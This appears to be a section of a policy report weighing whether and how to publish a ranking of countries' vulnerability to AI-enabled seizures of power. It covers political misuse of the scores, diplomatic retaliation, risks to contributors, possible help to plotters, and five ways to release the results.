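Most other governments' scores would depend partly on systems they don't build. Suppose a small country's police use an American or Chinese model and the developer won't let anyone examine it. The country would lose points, and its interior minister could do little except switch suppliers or do without a model. The government would have good reason to complain but few ways to retaliate. The supplier might object too, because it could lose the next contract over a customer's low score.

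Some of these governments may be more sympathetic. In September 2026, twenty countries, including Germany and Canada but not the United States, called for a global body to oversee AI (Hallas, 2026, *Twenty-nation coalition calls for global oversight body on AI*). It is much easier for a government to support a body that would oversee foreign companies than to accept a public score for its own army. Still, these twenty are a good place for a producer to start looking for governments willing to share data.

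### How politicians could use a score

An opposition party could cite the ranking to call its government coup-prone. Critics of the Trump administration already use democracy ratings this way. The Century Foundation, a progressive American think tank, scored US democracy at 57 out of 100 for 2025, down from 79 in 2024, and said that countries typically fall that far only when they have coups. When International IDEA published its critical report in September 2026, the left-leaning news site Common Dreams ran the headline *Report Finds Global Deterioration in Democracy—With US Under Trump Named 'Patient Zero'* (2026).

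This is a normal part of democratic politics, and one of the main ways a ranking could do good. It would become misleading if politicians treated a country's vulnerability as evidence that its government intends to seize power. A country could score badly because nobody audits its military AI, even if its president has no wish to stay in office beyond the legal limit. The opposition would have little incentive to explain the difference, which would give the government's supporters another reason to call the ranking's producer partisan.

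A government could also cite a bad score to justify emergency powers or a purge. The closest parallel is Turkey, where soldiers tried to seize power in July 2016. President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan's government then declared a state of emergency that lasted two years, and dismissed over 100,000 public employees by decree, including many teachers and academics. It did this without a ranking, but a ranking of vulnerability would give a ruler something to cite before anyone had attempted a coup. Leaders have used rankings as cover for things they already wanted to do, as Kelley pointed out about Doing Business.

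Such a ruler would usually be guarding against a coup that nobody was about to attempt. Good Authority's *Where are coups most likely to occur in 2017?* covers 161 countries and forecasts about five coup attempts that year. When the forecasters tested their model on 2016, it ranked Turkey 26th. Even if the five attempts expected in 2017 had all come in different countries among the top 26, the other 21 governments would have faced none. A producer could discourage this use of the ranking by counting sweeping emergency powers as a vulnerability in their own right, so that a president who took them would lower the country's score in the next edition.

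Rival states would use the scores against each other. Iran's state broadcaster ran International IDEA's findings the day they came out, under the headline *US democracy indicators hit 50-year low under Trump* (Press TV, 2026). The United States and Israel had bombed Iran in February. Press TV's coverage doesn't make the findings less accurate, but because of it an American official can more easily say that they serve the country's enemies.

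Critics may also attack a producer through its associates. *US leaves 66 anti-American, useless or wasteful international organisations* (2026), published by the partisan outlet Brussels Signal, links International IDEA to the billionaire George Soros through Freedom House. International IDEA uses studies by Freedom House, which the article says Soros's foundation supports. The producer of an AI ranking should expect critics to trace its money at least as far, and funding from an AI company would give them a much stronger argument.

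### The diplomatic costs and who would bear them

A government that dislikes its score can stop answering the producer's questions and deny visas to researchers. Freedom House can learn a lot from news reports, but few outsiders can see who controls an army's AI, so losing access would harm this ranking more than it harms Freedom House's. Readers would eventually get less accurate scores.

Local contributors would face the greatest personal danger. V-Dem's *Democracy Report 2026* (2026) draws on over 4,200 scholars and other country experts, and many people in a country can judge whether its elections are fair. But perhaps only a dozen know who can give orders to its military AI. Hiding their names would protect them less than it would protect election experts, because the security services could investigate all of them. Some of what they know would also be secret, so a government could prosecute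 them for espionage.

Governments that object to a ranking might also retaliate against the country that hosts its producer. In 2010 the Norwegian Nobel Committee awarded the Peace Prize to Liu Xiaobo, an imprisoned Chinese dissident. Norway's government doesn't choose the winner, but China froze high-level contacts and trade talks with Norway until December 2016. A ranking would probably cause less anger than a Nobel Prize, but a host government that remembers this dispute may still put quiet pressure on a university institute that publishes one.

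Everyone would be worse off if publishing the ranking damaged talks on AI safety. Trump and Xi met in Washington in September 2026 without reaching a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026), but their governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue*, 2026). Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said in November that he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Wider talks began in the summer, when all 193 UN member states met in Geneva for the first session of a global dialogue on AI governance (Brookings, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, 2026).

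China has interrupted talks on shared dangers before. In August 2022 it suspended climate talks with the United States for about three months because Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House, had visited Taiwan. A private institute's ranking would be a much smaller offence. Trump and Xi made their September agreements less than two weeks after International IDEA's report on the decline of American democracy, and China has received very low democracy ratings for decades. These ratings didn't concern AI, but the agreements suggest that both governments can ignore an unwelcome score when they want to talk.

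The danger would be greater if the producer used information from the talks or employed people who took part in them. Officials would have a reason to say less if they thought a frank answer about testing might lower their country's score. The producer would lose little if the talks suffered, so it may give this risk too little weight when it picks a publication date. It could at least avoid publishing in the weeks before a summit.

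### Whether a public list would help plotters

A ranking might show would-be plotters where seizing power would be easiest. The usual reply is that plotters already know their own country. A general can't choose to stage a coup in another country, and he knows far more about his fellow officers than he could learn from any index.

Lists of countries at risk of ordinary coups have also been public for years. Predictive Heuristics' *Taking stock of the risk of coups d’etat in 2017* (2017) continued a series that the political scientist Jay Ulfelder had published for 2012 to 2015. *Breaking point* (2025), from Denmark's state export and investment fund (EIFO), models which political regimes are most vulnerable to help companies manage risk. Businesses can also get Maplecroft's *Government Stability Index*, which covers the potential for an illegitimate transfer of power. Nobody seems to have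 shown that any of these helped a coup plotter.

Such lists are also a poor guide to timing. LSE's *Can We Predict Which Countries Are Most at Risk of a Coup?* describes student research on 150 countries over four decades. It reports that rapid political and economic changes predict coups more reliably than long-run conditions alone. A yearly ranking of laws and institutions would mostly measure those long-run conditions.

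The reply is weaker for outsiders who can choose between countries. Suppose a foreign group could attempt a takeover in any of 20 countries, 4 of which have no working safeguards. If it picks at random, it has a 20 percent chance of choosing one of the 4. If a ranking's 5 worst countries include 3 of the 4, picking at random from those 5 raises the chance to 60 percent. But the outsiders best able to carry out a takeover, such as a developer that supplies several armies or a foreign intelligence service, would usually have better information of their own.

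The details behind a score worry me-too plotters less than they should worry the producer.

A ranking could help someone planning to seize power, who needs a method more than a target. For example, a published finding that one contractor controls the passwords for every drone unit could reveal a method even to an insider, who may not know how another ministry's systems work. Software researchers face a similar problem, and often give a company about 90 days to fix a flaw before they publish it. The ranking's producer could publish the score for military AI immediately but withhold the technical details until someone had fixed the problem.

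### Five ways to release the results

The producer could release its findings in five main ways. The entries in this table are judgements based on how governments have treated other ratings.

| Form of release | Influence on governments | Resistance to pressure | Diplomatic cost | Most suitable producer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full ranks | High, if readers trust them | Low, since a tiny change can move a country | High | An independent institute with secure funding |
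| Broad bands | High near a border, lower elsewhere | Medium | High for countries in the worst band | An independent institute |
| Country profiles without comparison | Medium, mostly through local press and opposition | Fairly high | Medium | A non-profit or university with local experts |
| Confidential reports to governments | Depends on the government's goodwill | Low, since outsiders can't see what changed | Low, unless they leak | An intergovernmental body |
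| Voluntary peer review | Medium for members, almost none for others | Low to medium | Low | A group of willing states |

A full ranking would get the most attention, but its producer would struggle to defend each country's exact place. International IDEA (2025) publishes the range of places each country might hold. On its measure of representation, Germany came first but could have been anywhere from 1st to 10th. The United Kingdom rose ten places to 15th, with a possible range from 6th to 26th. International IDEA warns that many changes in rank aren't statistically significant. Scores for AI-enabled power seizure would probably be even less certain, because there is less evidence to base them on.

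Bands would hide much of this noise. If each band held 25 countries, nearly all of the United Kingdom's range would fall within the top band. But governments just below a cutoff would still press for one more point, and the label "highly vulnerable" might cause more offence than a rank of 87th.

Country profiles would let the producer explain which safeguard was missing. In its tracker of American democracy, Freedom House rates each area as stable, under pressure or a serious concern, without comparing the United States with other countries. If a producer rated many countries this way, journalists could count the serious concerns and make their own ranking. If it rated only a few, their governments could complain that it had singled them out.

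Confidential reports would suit an intergovernmental body, which depends on its members for money and access. Officials would probably answer more frankly, but a government could ask for softer wording without anyone outside noticing. The leak of a UN cable about Burundi shows that an organisation can lose access even over a confidential warning.

Peer review works only with governments that volunteer. The states that matter most might decline to take part, and the United States is already leaving the Venice Commission, a European body that advises countries on constitutional law. Reviewers may also criticize friendly governments less, as they do in the UN's human rights reviews, but governments in those reviews also took advice from friends more readily. Peer review might therefore achieve something among countries like the twenty that want a global oversight body.

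Dropping the scores wouldn't guarantee American support either. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) summarises the evidence on AI risks without ranking countries. Twenty-nine nations, the UN, the OECD and the European Union each nominated a member of its advisory panel, but the independent experts who wrote it had full discretion over the content. China backed the report, but the United States declined to.

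A commercial firm could sell the full ranking to subscribers. Few people would see it, so it would do little diplomatic damage, but most citizens would never learn how their country ranked.

### Warning citizens about their own government

Secrecy is particularly risky here because the person most likely to seize power may already run the government. If a producer sends a confidential report to a president who wants to stay in office illegally, the president learns which safeguards are missing and which still stand in his way, while the people who could stop him learn nothing. A secret warning about a bank at least goes to officials who usually want to prevent a collapse.

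*AI-amplified democratic backsliding* describes indices mainly as a way to raise awareness among citizens and organisations. It argues for measuring early signs because AI may make a slide into authoritarianism harder to reverse. If so, a warning kept secret until the danger is obvious may come too late.

A public warning would help more where citizens can still act on it. Where elections and courts work, voters can demand an audit, legislators can block a contract, and journalists can ask who commands the new systems. Where the ruler already controls the elections, courts, legislature and press, publication would do less good and put contributors in more danger. The case for publishing is therefore strongest in democracies, including the United States, where the government would also have the most freedom to attack the producer's funding.

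A producer that couldn't publish its report could send it to opposition leaders, senior judges and the legislature on the day the president received it. Someone outside his control would then know about the danger, but voters still wouldn't know about it when deciding whether to keep him in office.
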